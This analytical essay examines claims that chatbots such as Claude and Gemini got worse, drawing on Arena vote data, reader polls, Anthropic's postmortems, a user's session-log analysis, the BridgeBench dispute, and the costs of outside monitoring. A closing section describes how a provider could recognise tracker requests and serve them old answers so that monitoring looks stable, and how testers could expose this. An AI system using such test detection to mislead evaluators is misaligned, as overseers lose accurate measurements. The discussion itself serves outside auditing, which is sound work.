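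Who votes can still affect the results over short periods. On August 7, 2024, daily votes on the site jumped from about 5,800 to 7,500, and "both are bad" votes on fixed pairs rose by almost 9 points. Without that final week, the overall trend is 1.56 points a month.

Votes on the same models therefore very likely became harsher during these 15 months. Higher standards are probably a large part of the reason, but the data cannot show how large.

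### After August 2024

The rise cannot have continued at that rate for long. A pair that started at 17% would reach 100% in about four years.

In AI Engineer's *What Do Models Still Suck At?* (2026), Arena's Peter Gostev gives later figures for battles between the site's top 25 models. The share of "both are bad" votes was 17% to 20% before models began to reason at length, about 12% after OpenAI's first reasoning model, o1, and about 9% in early 2026. On expert software questions, the share fell from 23.5% in spring 2024 to 13% in early 2026.

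Gostev compares the best models of each period, not the same pairs over time, so these figures reflect both better answers and any change in standards or questions. They suggest that models improved about as fast as people's demands on them grew in the earlier period, and faster than those demands after 2024. Gostev thinks both expectations and prompts have shifted. The figures don't show whether people in 2026 would judge a pair of 2024 models more harshly than people did at the time.

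### A poll about Gemini

In October 2026 the technology site Android Authority asked its readers, "Do you feel that Google Gemini has gotten worse in recent months?" Of more than 1,200 voters, over 60% said yes, just under 20% said no, 14.6% were unsure and 5.6% did not use Gemini (Walker, 2026, *Google has a growing Gemini problem that readers find hard to ignore*). Excluding that last group, almost 65% said yes.

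The voters chose to take part, so the poll's error may be larger than the margin of less than 3 points that a random sample of Gemini's users would have. The poll appeared below Walker's *Wait, is Google Gemini really getting 'dumber'?* (2026), which quotes several complaints and calls Gemini "horrendous" as a phone assistant. If only a quarter of the readers who use Gemini thought it had got worse, but they were five times as likely to vote as the others, they would cast 62.5% of the votes. The poll also had no option for saying that Gemini had improved.

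The question asks people to compare Gemini today with their memory of it months ago, so people whose standards have risen may answer "yes" even if nothing else has changed. For some voters, though, the service had changed. *Survey shows Google's recent Gemini downgrade isn't going down well* (Walker, 2026) reports that on October 9 Google took its Pro models away from subscribers on the $4.99 plan and its newer models away from free users. The Czech site volny.centrum.cz adds that Gemini can choose a model automatically, and that paying users who reach certain limits can continue with the smaller Flash-Lite. People could therefore get worse answers even if none of Google's models had changed. Other voters may have been judging the phone assistant. In another poll on the same page, 46% of 909 voters called replacing Google Assistant with Gemini a downgrade.

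Gemini did much better in a poll that compared it with ChatGPT. In June 2026, 71.5% of over 2,000 voters preferred Gemini, according to Android Authority's *Survey says the gulf between ChatGPT and Gemini is wider than ever*. The two polls do not contradict each other, because someone can prefer Gemini to ChatGPT and still find it worse than it used to be.

The October poll shows that hundreds of readers were unhappy with Gemini, which is a good reason to test it. The poll would have been more informative if it had included a question about which plan people used and the same question about ChatGPT and Claude. If users of all three services had been equally unhappy, a general rise in standards would be a more likely explanation than a fault in Gemini.

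### What a complaint needs to count as evidence

Rzeczpospolita asked in a headline whether chatbots are getting less intelligent, and answered that users are getting more demanding. The study of Arena votes cannot support that answer, because it was deliberately limited to models that had not changed. It shows that people can become less satisfied with an unchanged model, but not how often companies make a model worse. The complaints about Claude Code in spring 2026 were correct, whether or not users' standards had changed by then.

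A complaint can be right even when a model is improving on average. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (2026) finds that an update can raise a model's average accuracy while causing it to fail on individual questions it used to answer correctly. *What Prompts Don't Say* (2025) compares versions of GPT-4o on things that users want but do not ask for. The August 2024 snapshot was 48% less likely than the May snapshot to write answers that were easy to skim. Chen, Zheng and Zhu correctly count both snapshots as fixed models, but a customer who moved from the May snapshot to the August one got a different service, and anyone who relied on skimmable answers had good reason to complain.

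To check a complaint, other people need enough detail to repeat what the user did. In *Gemini 2.5 Pro has gotten worse*, a post on Google's developer forum, Dennis1 wrote that the June version made more incorrect assumptions than the May 6 version. This is more useful than most complaints because it names both versions, but someone on the forum still had to ask for a specific task on which the older version had done better. A full record would include the date, the product and plan, the model and effort setting, the exact prompt, any earlier conversation and the answer. The date lets others compare the complaint with announced changes, tracker results and other users' reports.

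Old answers are especially useful because people can judge them by today's standard. A user can resend ten old prompts, remove the dates from the answers, put each old answer and its new counterpart in random order, and ask someone else to choose the better one. A higher standard makes both answers look worse, so it does not favor the old one. If the model has not changed, the judge should prefer the old answer about half the time. A split of nine to one or wider would then happen by chance only about 2% of the time, but a split of seven to three or wider would happen about 34% of the time.

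Picking only the prompts that once produced impressive answers biases the comparison in favor of the old answers. If someone asked a question five times and saved the best answer, that answer would beat a new one five times out of six even if the model were the same. Using every prompt from a particular week avoids this problem, and running each prompt several times also helps.

Some complaints are easy to check this way. Kevin Fleming, a reader whom Walker quotes, estimated that Gemini's answers had become less comprehensive by a factor of about five. If length is a fair measure of comprehensiveness, comparing ten old answers with ten new ones to the same prompts would be enough to confirm or rule out a drop that large. Confirming it would show that the service had changed for Fleming, but not that Google had configured Gemini to use less computing power, which was his explanation.

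## Tracing a decline to its cause

People who find that a chatbot has got worse often believe the company is short of computing power and has started serving something cheaper to run. Many Claude users said this about Anthropic in spring 2026. Anthropic admitted in April that Claude Code had got worse, but determining whether the company had weakened it to save computing power takes different evidence.

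### From a complaint to a motive

The usual accusation is that the company weakened the model to save computing power, and the evidence offered is that users complained and a measured score fell. The full argument has six steps.

| Step | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|
| The service got worse | Old and new answers to the same prompts, compared blind |
| A score fell by more than chance | The same tasks and settings, and enough runs |
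| The score and the complaints have the same cause | The same product, model and dates |
| That cause was a change by the company | Runs with and without the change, or a recovery once the company undid it |
| The company expected the change to lower quality | Its internal test results or an announcement |
| It made the change to save computing power | Internal records, or quality that drops when servers are busy |

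People who make the charge tend to infer the motive directly from the falling score. Even if each step were 80% likely given the ones above it, the whole charge would be only about 26% likely to be true.

Anthropic has published postmortems (accounts of what went wrong) for two episodes. Knowing the causes makes it possible to work out which outside tests could have found them. Because the accused company wrote the postmortems, they are better evidence about dates and mechanisms than about motives.

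### August and September 2025

Users began to report worse answers in early August 2025. Anthropic says it could not tell these reports from ordinary complaints until they became more frequent late in the month. It then found three faults.

One cause was a routing error that affected 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests when it began on August 5 and 16% at its peak. Anthropic corrected the routing on September 4, but the fix did not reach all customers until September 18. The error affected 30% of Claude Code users. Even a small share of misrouted requests can affect that many people. If 0.8% of requests were misrouted at random, someone who sent 45 requests would have a 30% chance of being affected at least once. But the routing was sticky, so the errors came in clusters. Some users had a whole session of bad answers while others saw nothing unusual, and their reports contradicted each other.

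From August 25 to September 2, a configuration error on Google chips caused Claude to occasionally choose tokens that made no sense in context. A few users who asked a question in English found Thai or Chinese characters in the answer, and some code contained obvious syntax errors.

The remaining fault sometimes removed the most probable token from consideration. Anthropic had used a workaround for a related problem since December 2024. On August 26 it replaced the workaround with what it thought was a proper fix, which exposed a deeper bug in a fast, approximate method of finding the most probable tokens. The method could return completely wrong results, but only for certain batch sizes and model configurations. The same prompt might work once and fail the next time, and turning on debugging tools could change the outcome. Anthropic confirmed the bug in Haiku 3.5 and suspected it in Opus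 3 and Sonnet 4. Its engineers could not reproduce it on Sonnet 4 but rolled back the change there as a precaution.

Anthropic runs benchmarks before it releases a change and then tries the change on a small group of users. These checks missed all three faults, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. An agent that writes a syntax error, for example, may see the error message, fix the line and still pass the task. The company also admits that it relied too much on noisy evaluations. Its privacy rules kept engineers from reading most conversations that users had not reported. Complaints jumped on August 29, the day of the load-balancing change that made the routing error worse, but nobody connected the two because the change was routine.

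An outsider would have needed a different test for each fault. The stray characters were the easiest to catch, because a program could search the answers to English prompts for Thai or Chinese script, with no answer key and hardly any false alarms. If one answer in 1,000 contained such characters, checking 3,000 answers would give a 95% chance of finding at least one. Anthropic doesn't say how common the characters were, but it has since added such a check.

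A tester could catch the missing tokens by using prompts with only one sensible continuation, such as "1, 2, 3, 4". A working endpoint will almost always continue with 5. The bug depended on batch size, which varies with how busy the servers are, so the tester would have to repeat the prompts at different hours.

The routing error was much harder to detect. Suppose a task's pass rate is normally 58% but half that on the wrong servers. If 0.8% of runs are affected, the overall pass rate falls by about 0.2 percentage points, which would take more than 350,000 runs to detect. If 16% are affected, it falls by 4.6 points, and about 900 runs would be enough, but the share was that high for only an hour.

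A tester could have learned more by running the same tasks at the same time through Anthropic's API and Google's cloud service. The routing error barely affected Google's customers, and the other two faults did not affect them. If results had worsened only on Anthropic's API, the cause would have had to be how Anthropic served the model, since the weights and tasks were the same on both services.

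Public trackers could offer little help at the time. AI Stupid Level started testing on August 8, three days after the routing error began, so it had no results from before the error. MarginLab built its tracker later, in response to the postmortem.

### March and April 2026

All three causes that Anthropic found for the spring 2026 decline were in Claude Code and related products, so trackers that use the API could not detect them.

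| Change | Active | Test that could have isolated it |
|---|---|---|
| Default effort lowered from high to medium | March 4 to April 7 | The same tasks at both settings on the same day |
| Earlier reasoning deleted at every turn after an idle hour | March 26 to April 10 | The same long task with and without a pause |
| Length limits added to the system prompt | April 16 to April 20 | The same model with and without the added lines |

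The lowered effort was the simplest change to test, because Anthropic had announced it in a dialog inside the product and users could switch back. A tester could have run both settings side by side and measured the difference. But this change cannot explain every complaint. On April 14, *Anthropic is facing a wave of user backlash* (Nolan, 2026) quoted Dimitris Papailiopoulos, a research manager at Microsoft, who wrote that Claude Code had been sloppy and had ignored instructions for two weeks even though he had set effort to maximum. Those two weeks probably overlapped with the bug that deleted earlier reasoning regardless of the effort setting.

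That bug appeared only after a session had been idle for an hour, which rarely happens in benchmarks but is common at work. Willison counted 11 idle sessions on his own computer and estimated that he prompted old sessions more than new ones. To find the bug, a tester would have needed to give the agent a task in two parts and wait an hour between them in half of the runs. Even this might have failed, because an unrelated change to how Claude Code displayed reasoning suppressed the bug in most command-line sessions. Anthropic's staff missed the bug for the same reason and took more than a week to find the cause.

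Token counts were another clue. Deleting reasoning at every turn kept the server from reusing its earlier calculations, and Anthropic believes this is why some users reached their usage limits sooner than expected. A tester who compared the number of reused tokens before and after a pause could have noticed the fault without judging Claude's work.

The length limits, which also held text between tool calls to 25 words, took effect the day Anthropic released Opus 4.7. A tracker that switched to the new model that day would have mixed the effect of the new instructions with that of the new model. The limits also affected Opus 4.6, so a tracker that kept testing the older model could have separated the two effects. But at 50 runs a day, four days of testing would detect a 3-point fall only about one time in seven.

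Anthropic found the cause by removing lines from the system prompt one at a time and rerunning its evaluations, one of which showed the 3% drop. Outsiders can do the same if they can read the prompt. According to InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints*, a Reddit user reported that instructions to be brief were still in the prompt after Anthropic had announced their removal. The user then wrote a program to counteract them and found that Claude's work improved. InfoQ treats this as confirmation of Anthropic's diagnosis, but the user seems to have been the only judge of the improvement and knew when the program was running.

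### What the trackers showed that spring

On April 6, 2026, MarginLab's tracker showed "Nominal", as a commenter pointed out in *Claude Code is unusable for complex engineering tasks with the Feb updates*, a Hacker News thread started by StanAngeloff. By then, the lowered effort had been in place for a month and the reasoning bug for 11 days.

"Nominal" meant only that no pass rate had fallen significantly below the baseline. If the baseline came from February, when high effort was the default, then medium effort probably did not have a large effect on MarginLab's tasks. A small effect is still possible, since even a month of runs would miss a 3-point fall almost four times in ten. Anthropic had found medium effort only slightly worse in its own tests. The nominal reading is almost no evidence about the reasoning bug if, as seems likely, the tracker started a new session for each task and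 never left one idle.

There is little other outside evidence. Benenson launched Code Canary on March 11, a week after the effort change, so it has no ratings from before the change. Brown does not mention a drop while Opus 4.6 was the current model. When the pass rate later fell under Opus 4.7, Brown suggested quantization, routing or load as possible causes. Any of these, or a change in the harness, could produce the same decline.

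The best-placed public tracker showed no significant decline during the weeks when Anthropic now says Claude Code was worse. The figures people circulated as proof came from one developer's session logs and from a benchmark whose tasks had changed.

### The analysis of 6,852 session files

In early April a GitHub account named stellaraccident posted a long complaint about Claude Code. PC Gamer's *AMD's senior director of AI thinks 'Claude has regressed'* links the account to Stella Laurenzo, senior director of AI at the chip company AMD. Her analysis covered 6,852 session files with 234,760 tool calls. *Extended Thinking Is Load-Bearing for Senior Engineering Workflows*, which appears under the name benvanik (2026), contains the same text and a note that Claude produced it from his data. The logs come from one group of software projects and do not represent Claude Code's users in general.

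The central claim is that Claude had begun to reason less. In early March Claude Code gradually stopped showing its reasoning, so the analysis estimated the length of the reasoning from a signature, a string of characters stored with each block of reasoning. In 7,146 blocks where both were available, their lengths had a correlation of 0.971. The estimated median length of the reasoning fell from about 2,200 characters between January 30 and February 8 to about 720 in late February.

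Claude's behavior changed too. It read 6.6 files per edit in the period up to February 12 and 2.0 after March 8. The share of edits to files it had not recently read rose from 6.2% to 33.7%. The user interrupted it 0.9 times per 1,000 tool calls in the early period and 11.4 times in late March.

Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code, replied on Hacker News as bcherny that the March change hid the reasoning but did not reduce it. Saved logs therefore no longer contained the reasoning, and Claude, when it analysed them, might have concluded from the gap that the reasoning had stopped. This explains one piece of evidence in the analysis, the absence of reasoning in the data arriving from Anthropic's servers, but not the fall in February, when the reasoning was still visible.

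Cherny pointed to two decisions by Anthropic to explain the February drop. The first was to switch Claude Code to adaptive thinking, in which the model determines how long to reason, when Opus 4.6 launched on February 9. The second was to make medium effort the default, but Cherny dated that change to March 3, too late to affect February. Adaptive thinking is therefore the likelier explanation. The baseline in the analysis ends on February 8, the day before Cherny's date for the switch, so the drop may largely reflect a new model with a new way of reasoning. That is a real change in the service, but it differs from quietly weakening the same model.

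The estimates also do not support the analysis's link between hidden reasoning and worse work. The median estimate was about 560 characters in the first days of March, before Claude Code hid much of the reasoning, and about 600 once all of it was hidden. If the signatures are reliable, Claude reasoned no less in the weeks when the user's interruptions multiplied. Users could have checked the signatures by turning the display back on in Claude Code's settings and comparing the two lengths again.

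The user's work had also changed. In February the user ran one to three sessions at a time on two parts of a project. In early March the user ran five to ten or more at a time, across ten projects. Some of these sessions started other agents to do research, and those agents made 26% of all requests in March. If one agent read a file and another edited it, the analysis may have counted that as an edit without reading. The number of files read per edit had already dropped from 21.8 in the last days of January to 6.3 in the following week, before the switch to adaptive thinking, so factors other than the switch could evidently change it a great deal.

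Two of the most striking comparisons are unreliable. A program that stopped Claude from giving up early stepped in 173 times after March 8 and never before, but the user wrote it in response to this behaviour, so there may have been no earlier interventions only because the program did not exist yet. The analysis also reports that requests to the model rose 80-fold, from 1,498 in February to 119,341 in March, while the number of user prompts stayed level. But it counts 5,608 prompts in February, and a prompt normally causes at least one request, so most of February's requests must be missing from the logs.

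InfoQ writes that the reported symptoms closely match the three causes in Anthropic's postmortem. The timing fits less well, because the estimated reasoning had shrunk by late February, before the first of the three changes on March 4. The analysis is reasonable evidence that Claude Code behaved differently for this user from mid-February onward, but weaker evidence for any particular cause.

Cherny later found signs of a cause that the postmortem does not list. He read five transcripts from another user, all recorded at high effort. Posting as bcherny, he reported that Claude had not reasoned at all on the turns where it made things up, such as a version number, while the turns with deep reasoning were correct. He suggested turning adaptive thinking off while the team investigated. One user replied that this made a huge difference, but another still got poor results. Five transcripts chosen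 because they went wrong cannot show how often the problem occurred. To find out, Anthropic would need to compare error rates on turns with and without reasoning across ordinary sessions. Measures such as median reasoning length would miss the problem, because a turn without reasoning leaves no block to measure.

### The BridgeBench dispute

In April 2026, BridgeMind, which runs the coding benchmark BridgeBench, announced on social media that Claude Opus 4.6 had been "nerfed", slang for deliberately weakened. The model's accuracy on a test of how often it invents facts had dropped from 83.3% to 68.3% within a week, and it had fallen from second place to tenth. The computer scientist Paul Calcraft replied that the earlier score came from six tasks and the later one from 30 (Okoth, 2026, *Viral BridgeBench Post Claims Claude Opus 4.6 Was 'Nerfed'*). On the six tasks in both tests, Opus had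 dropped from 87.6% to 85.4%, mostly because of a single invented fact.

Calcraft's figure is 87.6% and BridgeMind's is 83.3% for the same six tasks, so the two may have scored the answers differently. If the later figures are on the same scale, the 24 added tasks averaged about 64%, and adding them would have lowered the score of an unchanged model. BridgeMind ran each task only once, so there is no way to tell a two-point drop from chance. To support its claim, it would have needed to run the same 30 tasks several times on both dates. It could no longer do this for the earlier date, but it could have rerun some competing models on all 30 tasks to see whether their scores dropped too.

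The timing also counts against the claim. Okoth's article is dated April 13. If BridgeMind ran the second test in the two or three days before that, Anthropic had already restored high effort and fixed the reasoning bug, and had not yet added the length limits. In that case, none of the three known problems could have caused the decline, even if the decline was real.

The press reported two other measurements. Dave Kennedy, chief executive of the security firm TrustedSec, said his team had recorded a 47% drop in the quality of Claude's code, based on defects, security problems and completed tasks. This is far more than the 3% drop Anthropic measured for the length limits. Kennedy's team may have often encountered the reasoning bug, or its work may have become harder, but the figure alone cannot show which. The security company Veracode found that Opus 4.7 introduced a vulnerability in 52%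 of its test tasks. *Anthropic says engineering missteps were behind Claude Code's monthlong decline* (Nolan, 2026) presents this as a sign that the problems had affected Claude's code. But the rates for two older models, Opus 4.1 and Sonnet 4.5, were 51% and 50%, so Veracode's results show practically no decline.

### Whether Anthropic meant to save computing power

Anthropic has repeatedly denied deliberately degrading its models. In its 2025 postmortem, it wrote that it never reduces quality because of demand, time of day or server load. In April 2026, according to Techzine, Thariq Shihipar of the Claude Code team said that the company does not weaken its models to cope with peak load. Anthropic also denied any intentional degradation in the postmortem that followed.

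The suspicion had some basis. Anthropic told Fortune that demand had stretched its infrastructure, particularly at peak hours. It had suffered outages and tightened usage limits at busy times. A manager at OpenAI claimed in an internal memo that Anthropic had failed to secure enough computing power, though OpenAI is a competitor and not a neutral source. Anthropic therefore had a reason to save computing power, but it was already doing so openly by limiting usage, which reduced the need to do it secretly.

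Five of the six problems came from attempts to make Claude faster, cheaper to run or less wordy. The stray characters came from a performance optimization, and the missing tokens from a shortcut for finding the most likely ones. Medium effort, the clearing of old reasoning and the length limits all reduced the number of tokens. The sixth problem, the routing error, had a different origin. Users who suspected that efficiency had something to do with the decline were therefore largely right, although a change meant to save computing can do unintended damage.

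For example, a commenter quoted by InfoQ suspected that the change behind the reasoning bug was really meant to cut Anthropic's cost for idle sessions, and that "latency" was an excuse. Cherny had explained that a user who returned to a very long conversation after an hour would use up a large part of their allowance on the next message. Clearing old reasoning would have saved money for both sides, so we can't tell from the design whose costs mattered more. But the bug made the servers repeat work at every turn, which probably used more computing power, so a company trying to save money would not have chosen it.

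The change to medium effort comes closest to fitting the accusation. Anthropic made it deliberately, and its own tests had shown slightly lower intelligence at that setting. In return, users got faster answers and could do more within their usage limits, and each request took less computing. Anthropic announced the change in its public changelog and in the product, but many users complained that they had not known about it. Nolan adds that people with the Pro version of Claude's desktop application could not change the setting at the time.

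Whether this counts as weakening the model depends on what "weakening" means. The weights stayed the same, so Anthropic can truthfully say that it did not degrade the model. But customers who never changed the settings got slightly worse work at the same price, because of a decision that Anthropic knew would reduce quality. The evidence supports this milder charge, but not the claim that Anthropic secretly served a worse model to relieve its servers. Anthropic also restored high effort in April, while computing power was still scarce, and gave Opus 4.7 an even higher default. Public pressure may explain those changes, but they are not what one would expect if the shortage had determined the setting.

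Companies also give people weaker answers for reasons unrelated to cost. When safety classifiers flagged a prompt to Claude Fable 5, Anthropic's own applications passed it to the weaker Opus 4.8. *Claude’s Benchmark Problems* explains that Claude Code recorded the switch only in a separate log entry, so evaluators had to search the logs to find out which model had done a task. The classifiers looked for questions about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and the engineering of AI models. A tester who saw a lower score on such tasks could correctly suspect that another model had answered but mistakenly blame a shortage of chips. Reddit users have also complained that Claude Code hands parts of a job to the cheaper Haiku model more often than they expect. These handoffs appear only in its detailed logs.

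Other companies have also made both deliberate and accidental changes. OpenAI shortened some of ChatGPT's thinking times on purpose and one by accident, while Google deliberately moved Gemini users on the free and cheapest paid plans to weaker models.

### How an outsider could test the denial

Anthropic's statement about time of day and server load is specific enough to test. A tester could give Claude Code the same tasks at busy and quiet hours for several weeks, in random order and with the effort setting fixed. Detecting a 5-point difference in the pass rate would take about 1,500 runs at busy hours and 1,500 at quiet ones, or two months at 50 runs a day. The tester could also run the same tasks at the same hours with an open-weight model on their own computer, to check whether the test itself gives different results at certain times.

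The tester should choose the hours to compare in advance. Otherwise, an apparent pattern may come from a few hours with little data, as in Laurenzo's analysis. Laurenzo expected Claude to reason less during American working hours, but after March 8 found the opposite, an estimated 589 characters in working hours and 485 outside them. Laurenzo then took the spread between hours as a sign of rationing, because the highest hourly median was 8.8 times the lowest, compared with 2.6 times before. But the highest median, at 1 a.m., came from only 13 blocks of reasoning, and the next highest from 50. Without those two hours the ratio is 2.6, the same as before.

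A difference between Claude's answers at busy and quiet hours would not by itself contradict Anthropic, because larger batches alone can change some answers without making them worse. Even a real loss of quality at busy hours could be accidental. The 2025 bug that removed the most likely tokens appeared only at certain batch sizes, so it could have made Claude worse under load without anyone deciding to ration anything.

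The amount of text Claude produces would be more revealing and easier to measure. If the output for a given task varies by about 30% from run to run, 200 runs at busy hours and 200 at quiet ones would detect a 10% cut more than nine times out of ten. Rounding differences should lengthen some answers and shorten others, so a consistent cut at busy hours, with identical tasks and settings, would suggest that the servers limit reasoning according to load. Because Anthropic could treat its customers differently, the tester would have to repeat the comparison on a subscription, a business plan and the API. Cherny said in April that the company would test high effort as the default for business customers, so two plans could differ even at the same hour because of a setting the company had disclosed.

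## What money, access and independence allow outsiders to establish

Testing whether Claude Code gets worse at busy hours would take about 3,000 runs. When MarginLab was testing Opus 4.5, its operator estimated that 50 runs a day would cost $100 to $150 at API prices, or $2 to $3 a run. At that rate, the test would cost $6,000 to $9,000. By contrast, it costs an outsider 14 cents to check every hour for a year whether an endpoint's token probabilities have changed.

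### The price of a test

Chauvin and colleagues calculated the cost of monitoring one endpoint every hour at GPT-4.1 prices, which they put at $3 per million input tokens and $12 per million output tokens. They used the same prices for B3IT, their later method that needs only the first token of an answer. The table compares these costs with those of two benchmark trackers.

| Test | Schedule | Cost per year | What it measures |
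|---|---|---|---|
| Log probability tracking | 1 request an hour | $0.14 | Shifts in token probabilities |
| B3IT | 15 requests an hour | $2.20 | Shifts in the first token |
| Equality testing | 25 short answers an hour | $146 | Shifts in longer answers |
| Algebra questions | 100 questions an hour | $332 | Accuracy on each question |
| DailyBench | 5 models, 4 times a day | $1,825 | Scores on a mixed benchmark |
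| MarginLab, subscription | 50 tasks a day | $2,400 | Claude Code's pass rate |
| MarginLab, API prices | 50 tasks a day | $36,500 to $54,750 | Claude Code's pass rate |

The 14 cents pays for 8,760 requests, one an hour for a year, each sending the letter "x" and getting a one-token reply. On the inexpensive endpoints in B3IT's field trial, hourly checks would cost $0.52 a year per endpoint instead of $2.20, plus half a cent to find suitable prompts. The researchers checked the 53 endpoints only once a day for 23 days, so the trial's requests would have cost about 30 cents in total.

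These tests are cheap because most changes to a model's weights show up even in a single token. But to show whether it can still repair a program, an agent has to read the files, write the code and run the tests, all for one pass or fail. One run costs the same as 120,000 to 185,000 of the "x" requests. Results also vary widely by chance, so the tester has to pay for hundreds or thousands of runs.

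Princeton's leaderboard page *Claude Code* gives similar prices for a different benchmark, CORE-Bench Hard. One full run cost $87 with Opus 4.5 and $332 with the older Opus 4.1. The scores on the page are consistent with a 45-task benchmark, so Opus 4.5 would have cost just under $2 per task.

Most outsiders can't afford to detect small declines in a model's performance, because each run costs $2 to $3. Running 300 tasks five or ten times a day, as the SWE-bench creator wanted MarginLab to do, would cost $3,000 to $9,000 a day. Anthropic's 2025 routing error affected 0.8% of requests in its early days. Detecting it then would have taken more than 350,000 runs and cost at least $700,000.

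MarginLab avoided most of the cost by using a $200-a-month subscription, which works out at about 13 cents a run. It could afford daily tests only because Anthropic sold subscribers so much use for a flat fee. If Anthropic tightened the usage limits, MarginLab would have to run fewer tasks or pay many times as much.

Even a small expense can end a project that has no income. In 2025, Jacob Phillips started DailyBench, which tested five models four times a day on a version of HELM Lite, a set of tests from Stanford University. According to Chauvin and colleagues, the project ended after 40 days because it cost $5 a day. The total was about $200, or 25 cents each time a model was tested. DailyBench could detect a decline only during those 40 days, and most of the faults that Anthropic has since described occurred at unpredictable times and lasted a few days or weeks.

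A volunteer can save money by asking fewer questions, but will learn less about the model. LLM Weather's *About & Methodology* describes a tracker that sends seven fixed prompts six times a day and has other language models judge the answers. If a model improves on one prompt and gets worse on another in the same run, the site marks it as down. If each prompt had a 5% chance of looking worse by chance, at least one of the seven would look worse in 30% of runs, and an unchanged model would get almost two "down" marks a day on average. The site acknowledges that a model could get worse at tasks the prompts don't cover, and that the judges could change at the same time as the models they judge.

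Chauvin and colleagues suggest using a cheap test as an alarm that prompts a fuller investigation. A tester could pay for 1,400 programming runs while a model is new and repeat them only after an alarm. Both sets of runs together would cost $5,600 to $8,400 and usually reveal a five-point fall. At the average rate of 0.86 detected changes per endpoint per year, the tester would repeat the runs less than once a year. This is much cheaper than daily runs at API prices, but it misses changes that the cheap test can't detect, including product faults such as those in Claude Code in spring 2026.

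### What companies do not show

Log probabilities are the most useful data that many companies withhold. Chauvin and colleagues sent requests to 813 endpoints listed on OpenRouter. Of the 710 that answered, 164 returned log probabilities. A tester who can't see them has to estimate each probability by counting how often a token appears. Estimating a probability near 50% to within one percentage point this way takes about 9,600 answers, while a log probability gives the figure in one answer, apart from small fluctuations.

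A company that withholds log probabilities may be protecting its model or its customers rather than avoiding scrutiny. Researchers have used log probabilities to work out the internal dimensions of a closed model and to extract one layer of its weights. They have also used them to reconstruct a prompt from the model's output.

A minimum length for answers is a smaller problem. On September 24, 2025, OpenAI began requiring at least 16 tokens of output from GPT-4.1 models reached through OpenRouter. This would raise the yearly cost of log probability tracking from $0.14 to about $1.70. OpenAI's own API still accepted one-token requests, so the change was probably not meant to stop testers.

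Hidden reasoning is harder to get around. When an endpoint did not answer B3IT's prompts with reasoning switched off, the researchers turned on a small amount of reasoning and used its first word instead. This failed for two open-weight models on Amazon's cloud service, gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b, because Amazon did not return the reasoning. Anyone can download and study these models, but Amazon's customers could not use B3IT to check the copies they were paying for.

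Waiting for the first visible word after the reasoning would raise the cost of B3IT's schedule from $2.20 to about $790 a year at GPT-4.1 prices, if the model first wrote 500 hidden tokens and the company charged for them. The visible word would also depend on reasoning that differs between requests, which would make small changes in the model harder to detect.

Tests of the API also miss changes to consumer products. On three occasions in 2025, xAI's chatbot Grok ran on the social network X with a modified system prompt. The company blamed rogue employees for two of them and a bad update for the third. API testers write their own system prompts, so their tests would have shown no change while people on X were getting different answers.

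Finally, outsiders cannot see a company's internal logs and version records. These could show which version of a model answered a request, when engineers changed it and the results of their own tests. Sending more requests cannot replace this information, because different causes can produce the same change in the answers.

Cryptography could close part of this gap. zkLLM lets a company prove that an answer came from a particular model without revealing its weights. Chauvin and colleagues report that a proof takes several minutes for a model with 13 billion parameters, which is far too long for a commercial service. A faster method, TOPLOC, also needs the company's cooperation. Even a perfect proof would show only that the weights were the same, so a customer could still get worse answers because of a new system prompt or a bug in the harness.

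### What the terms of service allow

Companies' terms are much more permissive for tests through the API than for tests of consumer products. Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service*, which cover its API, do not ban testing or benchmarking, though they forbid customers from building competing products or reverse engineering the service. Customers own the answers they receive, which makes it easier to publish them as evidence. But Anthropic can end the agreement with 30 days' notice without giving a reason.

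OpenAI's current agreement for API and business customers took effect on January 1, 2026, according to ConductAtlas (2026), a site that tracks changes in companies' terms. A version from May 2025 barred customers from extracting data "other than as permitted through the Services". Ordinary API requests fit that wording, since they are meant to get answers for a program to use. The ban on reverse engineering is less clear. A test that only checks whether answers have changed seems safe, but a company might object to one designed to uncover details of a hidden model.

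The consumer terms are stricter. OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026) forbid users to "automatically or programmatically extract data or Output" from ChatGPT and its other services for individuals, or to get around rate limits. The *Europe Terms of Use* contain the same ban on automatic extraction. Read literally, these terms allow a person to type 50 test questions into ChatGPT every morning but not to have a script do it. At two minutes a question, that would take 100 minutes a day, and collecting the 2,100 answers needed to detect a three-point fall from a known pass rate of 58% would take 70 hours.

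Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025) forbid automated access unless the user has an API key or Anthropic explicitly permits it. Claude Code itself works through tasks automatically, but the terms do not make clear whether trackers may use it on an ordinary subscription to run unattended daily benchmarks.

The terms also affect what a tester can accuse a company of. Anthropic reserves the right to modify its consumer services at any time without notice, so proof of a silent update does not show that it broke its agreement with those users. Under OpenAI's May 2025 agreement with business customers, by contrast, the company had to notify them if an update materially reduced what the service could do, and they could then cancel. To invoke that clause, a customer would have needed evidence of reduced performance, not just a shift in the reply to "x".

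### How a company could recognise a test

A company that wanted its model to look stable could treat testers differently from other users. Log probability tracking is easy to recognise, because the same account sends a single letter every hour and asks for one token with its log probabilities. B3IT's one-token prompts at temperature zero are almost as unusual, and the researchers have published the code for both methods. A simple text filter could also detect SWE-Bench Pro's public tasks.

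The company could then send these requests to an old copy of the model or return stored answers. Chauvin and colleagues mention both possibilities but report no case of either. In the closest documented case, Meta submitted a special version of Llama 4 Maverick to Chatbot Arena, so it did not need to detect any tests.

A tester could expose such a scheme by adding prompts that the company does not expect, since storing answers to every possible prompt would take far too much memory. If the reply to "x" stays the same for months while replies to many new prompts suddenly shift, the company may be treating "x" differently. Stored log probabilities might also be suspiciously steady unless the company added convincing noise, since GPT-4.1's real ones vary from request to request.

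Testers could also compare accounts. If a known tester's account gets the old answers while other customers get new ones, the company would need to explain the difference. Testers cannot open accounts under false names, because both companies require accurate information from consumers and Anthropic may ask API customers to help verify their identity. But volunteers could each run the same test on their own API account at irregular times. Differences between accounts would not prove deception, since a company may try a new version on some customers first or, as in Anthropic's routing error, keep sending the same people to faulty servers.

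A set of private tasks is the best protection for performance tests. If a model's pass rate holds up on the public tasks but falls on comparable private ones, the public results no longer represent what customers get. The tester has to run both sets often enough to rule out chance, which roughly doubles the cost.

Chauvin and colleagues argue that getting caught doing this would damage a company's reputation more than an undisclosed update would. That is a good argument about a large developer with many business customers, but a weaker one about a small reseller that can close and reopen under another name.

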